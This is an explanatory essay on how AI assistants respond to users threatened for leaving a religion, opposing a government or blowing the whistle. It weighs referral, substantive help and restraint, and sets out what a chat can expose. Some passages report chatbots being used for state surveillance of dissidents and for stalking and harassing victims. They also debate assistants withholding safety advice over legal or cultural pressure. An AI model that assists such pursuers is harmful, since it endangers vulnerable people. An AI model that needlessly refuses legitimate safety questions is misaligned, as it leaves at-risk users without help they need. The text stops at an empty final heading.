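# How AI assistants should help users who face threats for leaving or criticizing a community

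## Who is threatened for leaving or criticizing, and what they ask an AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini receive questions from people who are in danger because they have left a religion, opposed a government or reported wrongdoing. These users ask how to stay safe, write anonymously, move away and speak publicly. People disagree about how an assistant should respond. A careless answer can expose the user, and a refusal can leave them with nobody else to ask. The company that runs the assistant usually can't tell who is typing or who else will read the reply.

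An apostate is a person who has left a religion, whether or not they have told anyone. A dissident opposes a government or ruling group, openly or in secret. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing they learned of through their work or membership of a group. Some people fit more than one description. Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a Tanzanian activist and whistleblower, fled her country in 2020 after threats. In January 2025, armed men in Nairobi briefly abducted her, assaulted her and tried to get into her phone, as Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recount in *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026).

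All of these people face someone who wants to find them, expose them, punish them or bring them back. Often that person knows them personally. An online fraudster will take money from anybody, but a father or a line manager is after one particular person, and may know how she writes, who her friends are and perhaps the code to her phone.

Apostates, dissidents and whistleblowers face different pursuers and different legal situations. Apostates are typically pursued by a relative or neighbour, and in some countries by the state as well. In those countries, apostates have to confess to a crime to report a threat to the police. Dissidents face a state with police, spyware and embassies. For those in exile, the law is against them at home but, at least formally, protects them in the country where they now live. Whistleblowers usually face an employer, who may own the computer that holds the evidence.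 A statute often protects them, but that protection can depend on reporting to the right body in the right way.

### What the counts cover

Humanists International, an umbrella body for humanist and atheist organisations, publishes the most recent worldwide figures on apostasy in its annual Freedom of Thought Report. The 2025 edition lists 65 countries where people can be imprisoned for blasphemy and 12 where they can be sentenced to death for apostasy or blasphemy, according to Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026).

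Those counts show which punishments the law allows, not how often courts impose them. Humanists International assesses each country against 59 set statements, and its summary of punishments records the worst possible sentence for blasphemy, apostasy or a closely related offence. The totals also depend on the definition. For the 2024 edition, Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) gave 89 countries with blasphemy laws, including de facto ones against "hurting religious sentiments", while Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* (2025) gave 91. The second figure's breakdown includes apostasy, which probably explains the extra two.

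The clearest count of apostasy laws alone is from 2019. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* reports apostasy laws in 22 of 198 countries and territories: 13 in the Middle East and North Africa, seven in Asia and the Pacific, and two in sub-Saharan Africa. The count includes any restriction on conversion and any penalty for leaving a faith, enforced or not, so the 22 vary in how they treat people who leave. In Algeria, a convert from Islam loses the right to inherit, while Brunei introduced a law in 2019 that allows execution for apostasy.

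At least ten countries had a death penalty for apostasy itself in 2021, according to the National Secular Society's *Death sentence for apostasy in nearly a dozen countries, report says* (2021): Afghanistan, Iran, Malaysia, the Maldives, Mauritania, Nigeria, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The list omits Brunei, so the full number may be higher.

Counting laws or executions is a poor way to judge the danger. Pakistani courts sentenced at least 17 people to death for blasphemy in 2019, though Pew Research Center noted that, at the time of that count, the government had never executed anyone for it. But an accusation can put a life at risk long before any trial, as Andrew Copson wrote in the preface to the 2024 edition of the Freedom of Thought Report. Over four years, Humanists International received more than 700 requests for help from non-religious people, and 62%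 of them cited allegations of blasphemy as a primary concern. That percentage covers only people who knew of the organisation and dared to write to it, so we can infer little from it about those who have told nobody.

The best-known figures on threats to dissidents cover transnational repression, a state's attempts to silence its critics in other countries. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political freedom, recorded 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, and Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan count at least 54 responsible governments. The US State Department's human rights reports for 2024 describe the practice in relation to 51 governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy*. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up about three quarters of the 2025 incidents, and both normally need the cooperation of the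 country where the exile lives. In February 2025, for example, Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after holding them in immigration detention for more than a decade.

Freedom House counts only direct, physical incidents that it can document. It leaves out people deported from the United States whose fate nobody could establish. In 2025, US authorities sent dozens of asylum-seekers, including Christian converts, back to Iran on chartered flights, and what happened to them is unknown. The fall from 160 incidents in Freedom House's *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* (2025) to 126 a year later is therefore weak evidence that exiles are safer. Pressure through relatives is a bigger omission. For example, the count doesn't include police visiting an exile's mother and asking her to have a word with her son. In an earlier report, Freedom House called its recorded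 attacks "the tip of the iceberg" because it had not systematically tracked digital harassment or "coercion by proxy".

Retaliation against whistleblowers is even harder to count. Apostasy laws are public and newspapers may report a kidnapping, but an employer can punish a whistleblower with a poor appraisal, a worse shift or redundancy and give another reason for it. Researchers who want a rate mostly have to ask employees whether they reported anything and what happened next. The rate then depends on who counts as having reported, whether being shunned at work counts as retaliation, and whether the survey reaches people who lost their jobs. Any single worldwide rate would be less reliable than the counts of laws and incidents, which are already shaky.

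### Three invented cases

The three people described here are invented, though nothing about their situations is far-fetched.

The first is a 22-year-old woman who no longer believes in her family's religion and has told no one. She lives with her family in a country that punishes apostasy, shares a phone with them, and has no income.

The second is a critic of his government who now lives in exile and publishes under his own name. He can say what he likes there, and the state can't easily reach him, but it can easily reach his parents, who still live in his home country.

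The third is a hospital accountant who has found that his employer bills insurers for treatment nobody received. He is one of six people with access to the records that prove it. If he reports what is in them, the hospital can narrow the source to those six people without examining his writing.

### What puts these users at risk

Computer-security researchers use the term at-risk user for someone who is more likely than most people to suffer a digital attack, or who would be harmed more by one. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021) give the standard account in *SoK*. They screened 6,428 conference papers from 2016 to 2020, added a few from other sources, and arrived at a set of 85 covering 31 populations, from children and refugees to journalists and survivors of partner abuse. They identified ten risk factors across these populations.

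The 31 populations include activists and refugees but not apostates or whistleblowers, so the framework applies directly to the exile and by extension to apostates and whistleblowers. The extension is reasonable because the factors describe circumstances and don't depend on what a group is called.

Three of the factors are societal. *Legal or political* risk comes from governments that can seize devices, pressure phone companies or cut off the internet. It affects the exile and the young woman, but hardly affects the accountant unless the state runs his hospital. *Oppression or stigmatization* is hostility from society at large. It makes blackmail possible, because someone who learns the woman's secret can threaten to tell. The exile may face this hostility from loyal compatriots abroad, and the accountant, more mildly, from colleagues who think of him as an informer. *Social expectations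 and norms* covers what a community takes for granted but the designers of a technology did not. One of the studies in the review found that families in South Asia expected women to share devices and accounts with them, which is the young woman's difficulty. The accountant is expected to be loyal to the team.

Three more involve relationships, and here attackers tend to target one chosen person. A *relationship with the attacker* brings physical access, authority and detailed knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from partner abuse and human trafficking, but the young woman's family has all three advantages, and the accountant's manager has them to a fair degree. *Reliance on a third party* means depending on someone who is legitimately helping, as refugees depend on caseworkers who handle their documents. The exile may well be in that position. The young woman would be if she confided in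 a cousin, and the accountant will be once he hires a lawyer. *Access to other at-risk users* makes a person useful to attackers as a way to reach others. Attackers target journalists to reach their sources, and a state might hack the exile to learn who still writes to him from home. It might also target his parents to reach him. The woman could expose other secret unbelievers in an online group, and the accountant could expose a colleague who helped him.

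The last four factors are personal circumstances. *Prominence* draws focused attacks. Only the exile has it, though a whistleblower quickly gains it by going public. *Resource or time constraints* make every other factor worse. The young woman can't buy a second phone, and the accountant has a full-time job, so he has to work on his safety in the evenings. *Underserved accessibility needs* include language barriers as well as disability. Refugees in one study had trouble telling genuine callers from scammers when the call was in English, and an exile in a new country could easily have the same problem. *Access to a sensitive resource* is the accountant's main factor. In the reviewed papers, it mostly means that outsiders attack a person to get at data, but the accountant's danger comes from the data's owner. His access makes his report credible and also makes him easy to find. Warford and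 colleagues identify this factor as one that researchers have neglected.

In their review, Warford and colleagues group the ways people protect themselves into three categories: social strategies, distancing and technical measures. They warn that this is a list of what people do, which is sometimes ineffective.

The social strategies are asking family or friends for help, going to a trusted organisation, vetting strangers, revealing a secret first so that nobody else can use it, and pleading with the attacker to stop. The young woman can't use several of these, because her family is the threat and revealing her secret first would be a confession. The exile can use most of them, and because he is already known as a critic, openness gives him some protection. The accountant would normally get formal help from his employer's IT or legal departments, which work for his opponents.

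Distancing means saying less online, deleting accounts or abandoning devices. Most of the populations studied did some of this. People who withdraw also lose the contacts who might have helped them, and others may notice a sudden silence in an office of six or a family that shares one phone.

Technical measures include encrypted messaging, stronger logins, privacy settings, separate accounts, and tools such as Tor and virtual private networks that hide which sites a person visits. Activists in the Sudanese revolution used foreign SIM cards, invented US phone numbers online, and asked friends overseas to verify their social media accounts. Of the populations reviewed, only activists and journalists were reported to use Tor or virtual private networks. Other groups may not know about these tools or may not find them useful, or researchers may not have asked about them.

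The barriers help explain why people in danger often do little to protect themselves. One is competing priorities. A human rights activist in one study asked, "Should I spend half a day figuring out digital security, or do work?" Another is lack of knowledge, which is worst when the attacker is a state or lives in the same house. Some protections also rely on assumptions that are wrong for the user. Designers tend to assume that each device has one user, and that people can afford a phone, have ordinary memory and eyesight, and agree on what privacy is. US sanctions stopped one platform from recognising Sudanese phone numbers, so activists there could not turn on its two-step login. The young woman shares her phone with her brothers, so they can also see any verification code an app sends her.

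The literature leans heavily towards Western populations, as Warford and colleagues acknowledge, and above all towards the United States, where no law punishes leaving a religion. This weakness matters especially for apostates, because the framework might lead one to underrate dangers found in research elsewhere. For *The Politics of Fear and the Experience of Bangladeshi Religious Minority Communities*, Rifat, Das and colleagues (2024) spent six months interviewing Hindu, Buddhist and Indigenous people in Bangladesh about social media. They describe a recurring pattern in which someone posing online as a Hindu posts an insult to Islam, and a mob then attacks Hindu homes and temples. The interviewees belong to minority faiths and are not apostates, but the pattern suggests that keeping quiet online is only a partial defence where an accuser can write the offending post himself.

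### Threat models and four kinds of request

Advice that would protect one of the three invented people could be useless or harmful to another. Security specialists therefore start with a threat model, a description of who the pursuer is, what they can see or do, and what must be protected. The young woman's pursuer is her family, who can pick up the phone she uses at any moment, and she must hide that she doesn't believe. The exile's is a state that can read what he publishes and question his parents, and it already knows who he is. The accountant's is his employer, who can see who opened which file and when, and he needs to hide that he is the source.

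Apple's Lockdown Mode is an optional iPhone setting that switches off features which advanced spyware exploits, such as most kinds of message attachment. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first author's three months of using it. The paper concludes that Apple gave so little information about the threat model, meaning whom the setting is for and what it guards against, that people at risk would struggle to judge whether they needed it. None of the team was at risk, which limits what they could learn about fear or urgency but doesn't weaken the finding about missing information. The exile might be right to switch the setting on, but it would do next to nothing for the young woman, since her brothers don't need spyware to read a phone they already hold.

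The help a user needs also depends on when they ask. Mader and colleagues borrow a scheme that sorts users into four states: prevention, monitoring for signs of trouble, active attack, and recovery. "How do I delete my history?" is a routine question during prevention. During an active attack, with a parent at the door, the user needs a short answer they can act on immediately, and a list of twelve precautions is useless.

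What apostates, dissidents and whistleblowers ask for can be sorted roughly into four kinds.

- **Safety:** how to avoid discovery or harm while staying put. The young woman wants to know whether her family can see what she has been reading.
- **Anonymity:** how to write or report without anyone linking the text to its author. This is the accountant's first need.
- **Relocation:** how to get out, which covers money, documents, a place to go and possibly asylum.
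- **Speaking out:** whether and how to publish, testify or complain. The exile does it already, and wants to know what his next article might cost his parents.

The four kinds of request overlap. An accountant who asks for help wording a complaint is asking about speaking out, but if the draft quotes a figure that only six people have seen, he also has an anonymity problem that he may not have noticed. A request for help relocating can be the most dangerous of the four to have on a shared phone, because family members who see it will learn that the user plans to leave and roughly when.

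Nobody has published a large sample of what these three groups type into assistants, so the nearest evidence comes from Reddit. Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, used a language model to search more than two billion posts from 2021 to 2025 and found about four million in which someone wanted help with digital safety. When they checked a sample by hand, 93% of the posts the model had picked out were real requests. By the end of 2025, people were posting over 60,000 such requests a month. Scams accounted for 29% of requests, access to accounts for 21%, privacy tools and settings for 19%, and harassment for 11%. The posters are internet users in general, and people in the most danger may avoid public forums, so these shares don't show what an apostate or a whistleblower asks.

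The form of the questions probably carries over better than the topics. Standard guides offer rules such as "use the Tor browser", while the people posting wanted to know how a rule applied to them. One asked whether running a private entry point to the Tor network would defeat timing attacks by government agencies or make the user easier to single out. Others wanted an explanation for something odd that had happened, a next step, or someone to calm them down. Thomas and colleagues note that people have begun taking such questions to language models too. An assistant can answer at any hour and, unlike a printed guide, ask about the person's situation before advising. But to get an answer that fits, the young woman has to type out who she is afraid of and why, on the phone she shares with them.

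## Three views of what the assistant should do

Suppose the hospital accountant tells ChatGPT that his employer bills insurers for treatment nobody received. The assistant could tell him to stop typing and call a whistleblower lawyer. It could help him think through the report while telling him what it can't keep secret. Or it could decline, because the same message could come from the hospital's head of security, trying to work out what the accountant will do.

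Each of these answers, which can be called referral, help and restraint, has defenders. Most of them work with people in danger or build the products those people use. Few have written specifically about what an assistant should do for an apostate, a dissident or a whistleblower, and many are advising users, not companies. Several speak for survivors of partner abuse. Like the young woman, these survivors often live with the person they fear, but they seldom break a law by leaving.

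### Referral: warn the user off and hand over to people

Delphine Halgand-Mishra, head of The Signals Network, makes the clearest case for referral. Her organisation has supported hundreds of whistleblowers and journalists' sources. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, she tells anyone thinking of releasing sensitive information in the public interest to "stay away from generative AI chatbots".

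She fears that whistleblowers treat a chatbot as a confidant, a lawyer or a therapist, and tell it more than they should. The company keeps what they type, and other people can get hold of it. She cites a Stanford comparison of six US companies, all of which train their models on chats by default, and court orders to hand over conversations. In the mid-2000s Yahoo helped the Chinese government identify activists among its users, who then went to prison, and she points out that AI companies know much more about a person than an email address. She thinks whistleblowers are better off going to lawyers and support organisations, which understand confidentiality. She therefore advises them to "trust the human experts", keep anything sensitive out of chatbots, and use an encrypted messenger such as Signal.

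Dave Jochnowitz, a US whistleblower lawyer, puts more emphasis on that last step in an interview with Rastello, in *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI*. Most lawyers in the field will review a case for free, so he recommends sending it to 15 of them and seeing who calls back. In his view, using a chatbot adds only risk, because lawyers want inside information from a whistleblower and a chatbot has none. The first emails he receives have begun to sound alike, each announcing a high-stakes matter that will be a winning case for the firm. Whistleblowers who use a chatbot to draft their messages to a lawyer may also lose legal protection. In the United States, those messages are normally privileged, so the other side can't demand to see them. More than a dozen large US firms have advised clients about chatbots, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can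 be used in court*.

Advocates for abuse survivors raise the same problem of confidentiality. Laws require advocates, lawyers and health workers to keep a survivor's secrets, but the US National Network to End Domestic Violence warns in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) that companies didn't design mass-market chatbots to comply with those laws. Next Step, a local abuse service, warns that an abuser with access to the phone could read any safety plan the survivor has typed, and recommends talking to an advocate instead. This second warning fits the young woman's situation better, since her brothers wouldn't need a court order to read what is on her phone.

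Some professionals who handle such cases don't use AI on them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, runs a round-the-clock security helpline for activists and journalists. Its director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, told Kriesel, a journalist at Newsjunkie, that staff won't put a private request into an AI tool even to translate it, although people write to them in languages nobody on the team speaks. Al-Maskati was describing the team's own rule, not advising users.

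For dissidents, the closest warning to Halgand-Mishra's comes from the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships. Activists often ask whether someone could use their prompts against them. In *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025), Craig Vachon, who directs the foundation's AI programme, says yes. He advises anyone worried about a state to assume that others can collect and analyse whatever they type into a public model, and perhaps trace it back to them. The "only truly secure approach", he says, is to type nothing sensitive, or to use a model that protects privacy or runs on the user's own machine.

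But Vachon doesn't tell activists to stay away, and the same answer lists precautions for those who go ahead. They should connect through a virtual private network without signing in, leave out unusual phrases and personal details, use separate personas for separate subjects, and avoid relying on one model for everything sensitive. The foundation also runs AI workshops for activists. It shares Halgand-Mishra's account of the danger but doesn't adopt her conclusion. The newsletter doesn't discuss a drawback of its precautions. If the exile leaves out where his parents live and what the police said to them, he'll get a generic answer.

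All of this is advice to users, and an assistant becomes involved only when someone has already ignored it. On the referral view, the assistant should then say at once that the conversation isn't confidential, ask for no details, and name someone who can help. ChatGPT already does some of this. When a colleague of Halgand-Mishra posed as a whistleblower and asked whether it was safe to discuss her case, the reply included a warning that it "cannot guarantee anonymity beyond what you choose not to disclose". Halgand-Mishra also admits that several whistleblowers recently came to The Signals Network because ChatGPT had recommended it. She is proud of the recommendation but worries about what they told ChatGPT to get it.

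Referral works only if there is a human expert who can help this particular user, and whom the user can reach in time and without getting caught. People who favour help say there usually isn't one, and Halgand-Mishra's own figures are some evidence for this. The number of people who contacted The Signals Network rose 268% in 2025, to nearly four times the previous year's level, while the number it supported almost doubled. Unless the people who contacted it in 2025 needed support much less often, those who did need it were only about half as likely to get it as the year before.

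### Help: answer in substance and state the limits

The shortage of human help for apostates is easy to document. In *The last five years*, Wadsworth-Jones (2025) counts at least 655 non-religious people who had asked Humanists International for help since April 2020. The organisation gave 97 of them, about one in seven, in-depth support such as emergency grants, campaigning or backing for an asylum claim. Another 289, often secret atheists looking for company or a way out, got advice fitted to their circumstances. At least 240 got a link to a page listing other organisations. In June 2024 Humanists International paused the programme and stopped counting requests.

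In *A Necessary Evolution in Our Support for Humanists at Risk* (McLelland, 2025), the organisation's chief executive explained that demand had become overwhelming. The organisation would now reserve intensive casework for leaders and officers of its member groups. The young woman holds no such position, so she is left with an online library and a list of other places to try. Even in Britain, where leaving a religion is legal, help arrived late. *First ever UK helpline launched to support ex-religious people* quotes Donna Craine of Humanists UK, who thinks thousands of people there probably face these problems in isolation and many are very hard to reach.

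Dissidents have more organisations to turn to, but those organisations are short of money. Civil Rights Defenders' *Emergency Fund support for human rights defenders* (2026) reports that the fund supported 2,302 activists and family members in 2025, 57% more than in 2024, although its funding had shrunk. Temporary relocation was the most common form of support, at 42%. It was a record year for support, but the fund doesn't say how many people it turned away, so we know little about how many went without. Front Line Defenders, which also protects activists, judges that the gap between the risks activists face and the protection available widened in 2025.

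Access Now's helpline has 25 staff for the whole world. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that at least six other help desks closed after the United States cut its funding, and that some passed on their open cases. During protests and an internet shutdown in one country, the helpline received 50,000 requests at once. People there were sharing a template message to send to it because they had nowhere else to turn. The helpline can't support everyone in a surge like that, so it filters requests to reach as many people as possible and works with regional partners to vet the senders.

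The accountant is better placed, at least if he works in the United States, where lawyers will assess his claim for free. But that helps him less if he wants to know tonight whether his manager can see which files he opened.

Users also have to ask for human help, and someone may notice them doing so. The evidence on this comes from services for abuse survivors. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline has added Ruth, a chatbot built by the nonprofit The Parasol Cooperative, to its website. Marty Hand, the Hotline's technology chief, says a survivor sometimes can't safely contact a person or isn't ready to discuss the relationship with one. In a five-week pilot, visitors started nearly 8,000 conversations with Ruth, more than nine times what the Hotline had expected, and 78% of users found the replies helpful. One user wrote that they had been too afraid to talk to anyone, and that using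 AI "seemed a little easier to handle".

A chatbot called Sophia does more to hide the request. Spring ACT, the organisation behind it, designed the site so that closing the window swaps the page for a decoy and rewrites the browser history. Users can store evidence in an encrypted safe whose password is hidden inside an image, because a person who lives with her abuser can't leave passwords written down. More than 30,000 people have chatted with Sophia since late 2021, according to the European Investment Bank, which gave the project a prize. Similar services include Aimee, which Nonprofit Quarterly says helps survivors recognise abuse and decide what to do next, and the multilingual AinoAid, the subject of *From needs assessment to usability testing* (2025).

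These figures show that many people will confide in a machine when they can't or won't call a person, but not that anyone was safer afterwards. The users were also mostly survivors of abuse at home. The Hotline warns that ChatGPT and similar chatbots can do harm because they lack training in how to respond to trauma. The people behind Ruth and Sophia therefore argue for purpose-built chatbots, but no sizable one exists for secret apostates.

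The argument for having ChatGPT itself help is that people ask it anyway. Whistleblowers have used it to find The Signals Network, and Jochnowitz's clients draft their first emails with AI. Some British survivors of organised and ritual abuse describe their experience to ChatGPT before they tell a person, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse*, and a charity has had people arrive on ChatGPT's recommendation. Our Wave, which writes for survivors of sexual violence, says survivors may also be asking AI whether to report at all. It cites a finding that people who see an AI summary in their search results click through to a source only 8% of the time. If users of assistants behave similarly, many may read nothing beyond the assistant's reply, even when it gives only a helpline's name.

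OpenAI has come close to promising this kind of help. The *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, includes the commitment that people "should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information from our models". This commitment covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, but outside developers who build on its models may choose whether to follow it. The wording is general and mentions none of the three groups. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, which would cover much of what an apostate or dissident asks. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

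The commitment rests on a view about who should decide what is moral. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company trained its models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be ruling on morality for everyone. Some activists want a collaborator as well as information. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, in the Journal of Democracy, calls AI "a tool for liberty" that can level the playing field against dictators.

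On this view, the assistant should also state the limits of its help. If the young woman asks how to clear her browsing history, the assistant should tell her, and add that her brothers can open the conversation in which she asked. NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor’s Guide to AI* takes roughly this approach. It warns survivors that AI tools may give unsafe advice, and that most store what people type and sometimes share it. It then leaves them to choose whether and how to use AI "on your own terms". The network's statement on chatbot privacy sounds like an argument for referral, while its guide is closer to an argument for help. The two are consistent, because one can think a product unfit for survivors and still respect a survivor's decision to use it.

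The case for helping assumes that users who know the risks can judge them and are entitled to take them. Halgand-Mishra rejects this premise. She has already decided for whistleblowers as a group that it is "a risk not worth taking". Another argument against helping is that the warning usually comes too late, because the user has typed the secret before the assistant replies.

### Restraint: hold back because of law, norms or doubt

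Regulators, a company adapting its product to national markets, and people who work with victims each make only part of the case for restraint.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has acted on the legal argument. It demanded that Apple remove Maple AI, an assistant that encrypts conversations, from the Chinese App Store. According to the Human Rights Foundation, the regulator's stated reason was that the app could change public opinion or had a "capacity for social mobilization". The regulator was objecting to a private channel and didn't cite safety advice, but a state that fears mobilisation could use the same reason against an assistant that helps the exile plan his next article.

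A company can have a more sympathetic reason to obey. If it defies the regulator, its users in that country lose the product altogether. Maple's chief executive accepted that loss and refused to weaken the encryption "just to be in that market". By contrast, OpenAI's Model Spec counts keeping the company's licence to operate among three basic goals, and the rule against letting local versions override its main principles has an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to telling users what kind of information is missing, and why, when the law makes ChatGPT leave something out. It also repeats the commitment on safety-critical information. OpenAI doesn't say that it would withhold safety advice from an apostate, and it doesn't explain which promise would take priority in a country where the advice itself was illegal.

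OpenAI also makes a cultural argument in its statement. It says AI is becoming national infrastructure, like electricity, but only a few countries can build the most advanced models. The rest must adapt somebody else's, and their governments have repeatedly told OpenAI that they want more than a translation. OpenAI concludes that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values" as well as local law if it is to benefit these countries. People in a country that can't build its own model do have reason to object if every available assistant takes American assumptions about family and religion for granted. However, OpenAI says localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not its substance or the balance of facts.

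A government may want more than that. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes a planned version for the United Arab Emirates that would speak the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project told Semafor that the country hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* says the restrictions are meant to fit Emirati law and "societal values". The National Secular Society listed the Emirates among the countries with a death penalty for apostasy, so a secret apostate there would want to know what "societal values" covers. Neither article reports a plan to refuse such a person help. The global version of ChatGPT would also remain available, adjusted only where Emirati law prohibits content.

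Doubt about who is asking is a stronger reason for restraint, because it doesn't require siding with a government. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Pursuers use these products too, and Sabin (2026) reports in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that state-run surveillance operations around the world have turned to Claude. According to the anoni.net community's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, disrupted a series of these operations between January and July 2026 and classified some as transnational repression of dissidents abroad.

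Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital attacks on activists, want companies to detect and refuse such work, notify people about it and preserve the evidence (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*). They call for action against misuse by repressive states, not for caution towards exiles. But requests from people under threat can look like requests from those threatening them. "What would show that someone is about to leave?" could come from the young woman, who wants to avoid giving herself away, or from her father.

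Refuge, a British domestic violence charity, has found that chatbots can help abusers stalk and harass their victims and evade the police, according to CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026). People also try to misuse human helplines. Access Now vets first-time contacts, partly because some want to get into other people's accounts. An assistant can't phone a trusted partner organisation in the user's region to ask whether they are genuine.

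Yet advocates still talk with people they can't see. NNEDV's *Chat with Survivors* (2019), a guide for staff who answer online chats, warns that someone could pretend to be a survivor. It tells staff to answer specific questions anyway, but to share no personal information about anyone else. An assistant could follow the same rule by explaining how to check a phone for tracking while refusing to help trace a named person.

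An answer can also endanger a genuine user if it fails to account for something the assistant doesn't know. Specialists worry about escalation, in which a protective step increases the danger. If a woman removes spyware from her phone, for example, the man using it to watch her will notice that it has stopped working. For a related reason, Al-Maskati's helpline gives no general advice. Staff first work out the threat model and the person's resources, which can take six or seven months. Al-Maskati compares this to medicine: "Can I give you medicine without a scan?" This is one helpline's rule, and Al-Maskati doesn't apply it to assistants. When Kriesel pressed for something anyone could do, Al-Maskati did offer general tips, which suggests that even a strict practitioner considers some advice safe enough to give to strangers. One tip was to restart a phone at least twice a day, because some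 government spyware survives only in temporary memory.

Supporters of restraint assume that a less detailed answer does less harm when the assistant is unsure or an authority objects. Opponents disagree because the young woman remains in danger even if the assistant declines to discuss it, and if her father is the one asking, he already has the phone.

### What the three views share

The Chinese regulator differs from the others because its concern is public order, not the user's safety. The others agree that an assistant should not help a pursuer find or expose someone, and should not let the user believe that a conversation is more private, or an answer more complete, than it is. People from all three camps would tell the accountant not to paste in a record that only six people can open.

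The people who build chatbots for survivors also don't think a chatbot can replace a trained person. The National Domestic Violence Hotline says that its chatbot, Ruth, won't replace its advocates. Rhiana Spring, who founded Spring ACT, told the European Investment Bank that the main aim of its chatbot, Sophia, is to guide people to a human who can help. The dispute is over what the assistant should do before it hands the user over to a person, and what it should do if there is nobody to hand over to.

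Even a bare referral contains safety advice, so referral and help are less different than they sound. Halgand-Mishra recommends Signal, which is sensible for the accountant on his own phone. But a new messaging app on the young woman's shared phone would prompt questions from the people she shares it with. To refer her safely, an assistant has to ask whether she shares her phone or cover that possibility in its reply.

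### The questions that divide them

Nobody has to hold one view for every user. A reasonable person could want referral for the accountant, who has lawyers to call and a legal privilege to lose, and help for the young woman, who has neither. The exile might need help with his own accounts and restraint when he asks the assistant to unmask a suspected informer. How far each view should extend depends partly on facts that evidence could settle:

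- Who can read a conversation with an assistant, and does it expose the user more than the phone call or web search that would replace it?
- Can a careful writer stay anonymous, and does an assistant's editing make that easier?
- How often does safety advice from an assistant suit the person asking, and how often would it set off escalation?
- Does an assistant know the rules on asylum and on reporting wrongdoing well enough for someone to rely on it when a missed deadline could cost them their protection?
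- After a refusal or a bare referral, do users reach a human, ask a worse source, or give up?
- How often is the person asking the pursuer, and how much does an answer add to what a pursuer could find out anyway?

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts:

- Should the user or the company decide whether a risk is worth taking?
- Should a company obey a law that punishes the very thing the user needs protection for, if the alternative is to withdraw from the country and leave all its users there with nothing?
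- Do a community's norms give it any say over what a member may learn, or only a claim to courtesy?
- How many honest users may an assistant turn away in order to deny help to one pursuer?

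## What a conversation with an assistant can expose

Suppose the young woman has the family phone to herself for half an hour. She opens ChatGPT and types, "I don't believe in our religion any more. How do I stop my brothers finding out?" The message travels from the phone across a network to OpenAI's servers, and somebody could read it at each stage. She has most to fear from a brother who picks up the phone an hour later, although most public argument is about what the companies do with such messages.

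### On the phone

If a user is signed in, the app keeps the conversation in a list, under a title that usually reveals the subject. A family laptop signed in to the same account shows the same list, and a notification may show part of a reply on the lock screen.

Memory features can bring the subject up again weeks later. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford comparison that Halgand-Mishra cites, found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered chatbots that carry details from one conversation into the next. Microsoft and OpenAI switched this on by default. If a woman's brother uses the same account to plan a religious holiday, the reply could allude to her loss of faith. ChatGPT can also use its memories when it writes search queries, so outside search companies may receive a detail she gave only once.

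Sharing a conversation can also expose it. For a time, search engines could index ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so someone who meant to show a chat to one friend could have made it public. OpenAI removed the feature only after a public backlash.

At 22 she is too old for ChatGPT's parental controls, but they can apply to a 16-year-old with the same doubts. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they may get an email, text or push notification in rare cases where software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. That is sensible for most families, but if the teenager is distressed because she fears her parents' reaction to her unbelief, the alert goes to the people she is hiding it from. OpenAI limits the alert to what parents need to keep the teenager safe, but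 they can still ask her what it was about.

### On the way to the provider

Encryption protects messages between the phone and OpenAI. The phone company, or whoever runs the wifi, can normally see that the phone contacted ChatGPT and when, but can't read the messages. A virtual private network also hides the destination from them, although they can usually tell that someone is using one.

An organisation that manages the device can bypass this encryption, because its software reads the text on the device itself. Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend* describes a case from September 2025 in which a 13-year-old at a Florida school asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. The alert to staff came from Gaggle, a monitoring system the school used, and not from OpenAI. Police arrested the boy, who reportedly said it was a joke.

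The hospital accountant should assume that his employer can do the same on a work computer, even if he signs in to his own account. A work account is riskier still because the employer administers it. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* explains that Anthropic, for example, gives some administrators tools to see chats and files. Using a work account would expose his suspicions to the employer he needs to hide them from, even though it can look more private because AI companies usually keep business customers' conversations out of model training.

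### In the provider's records

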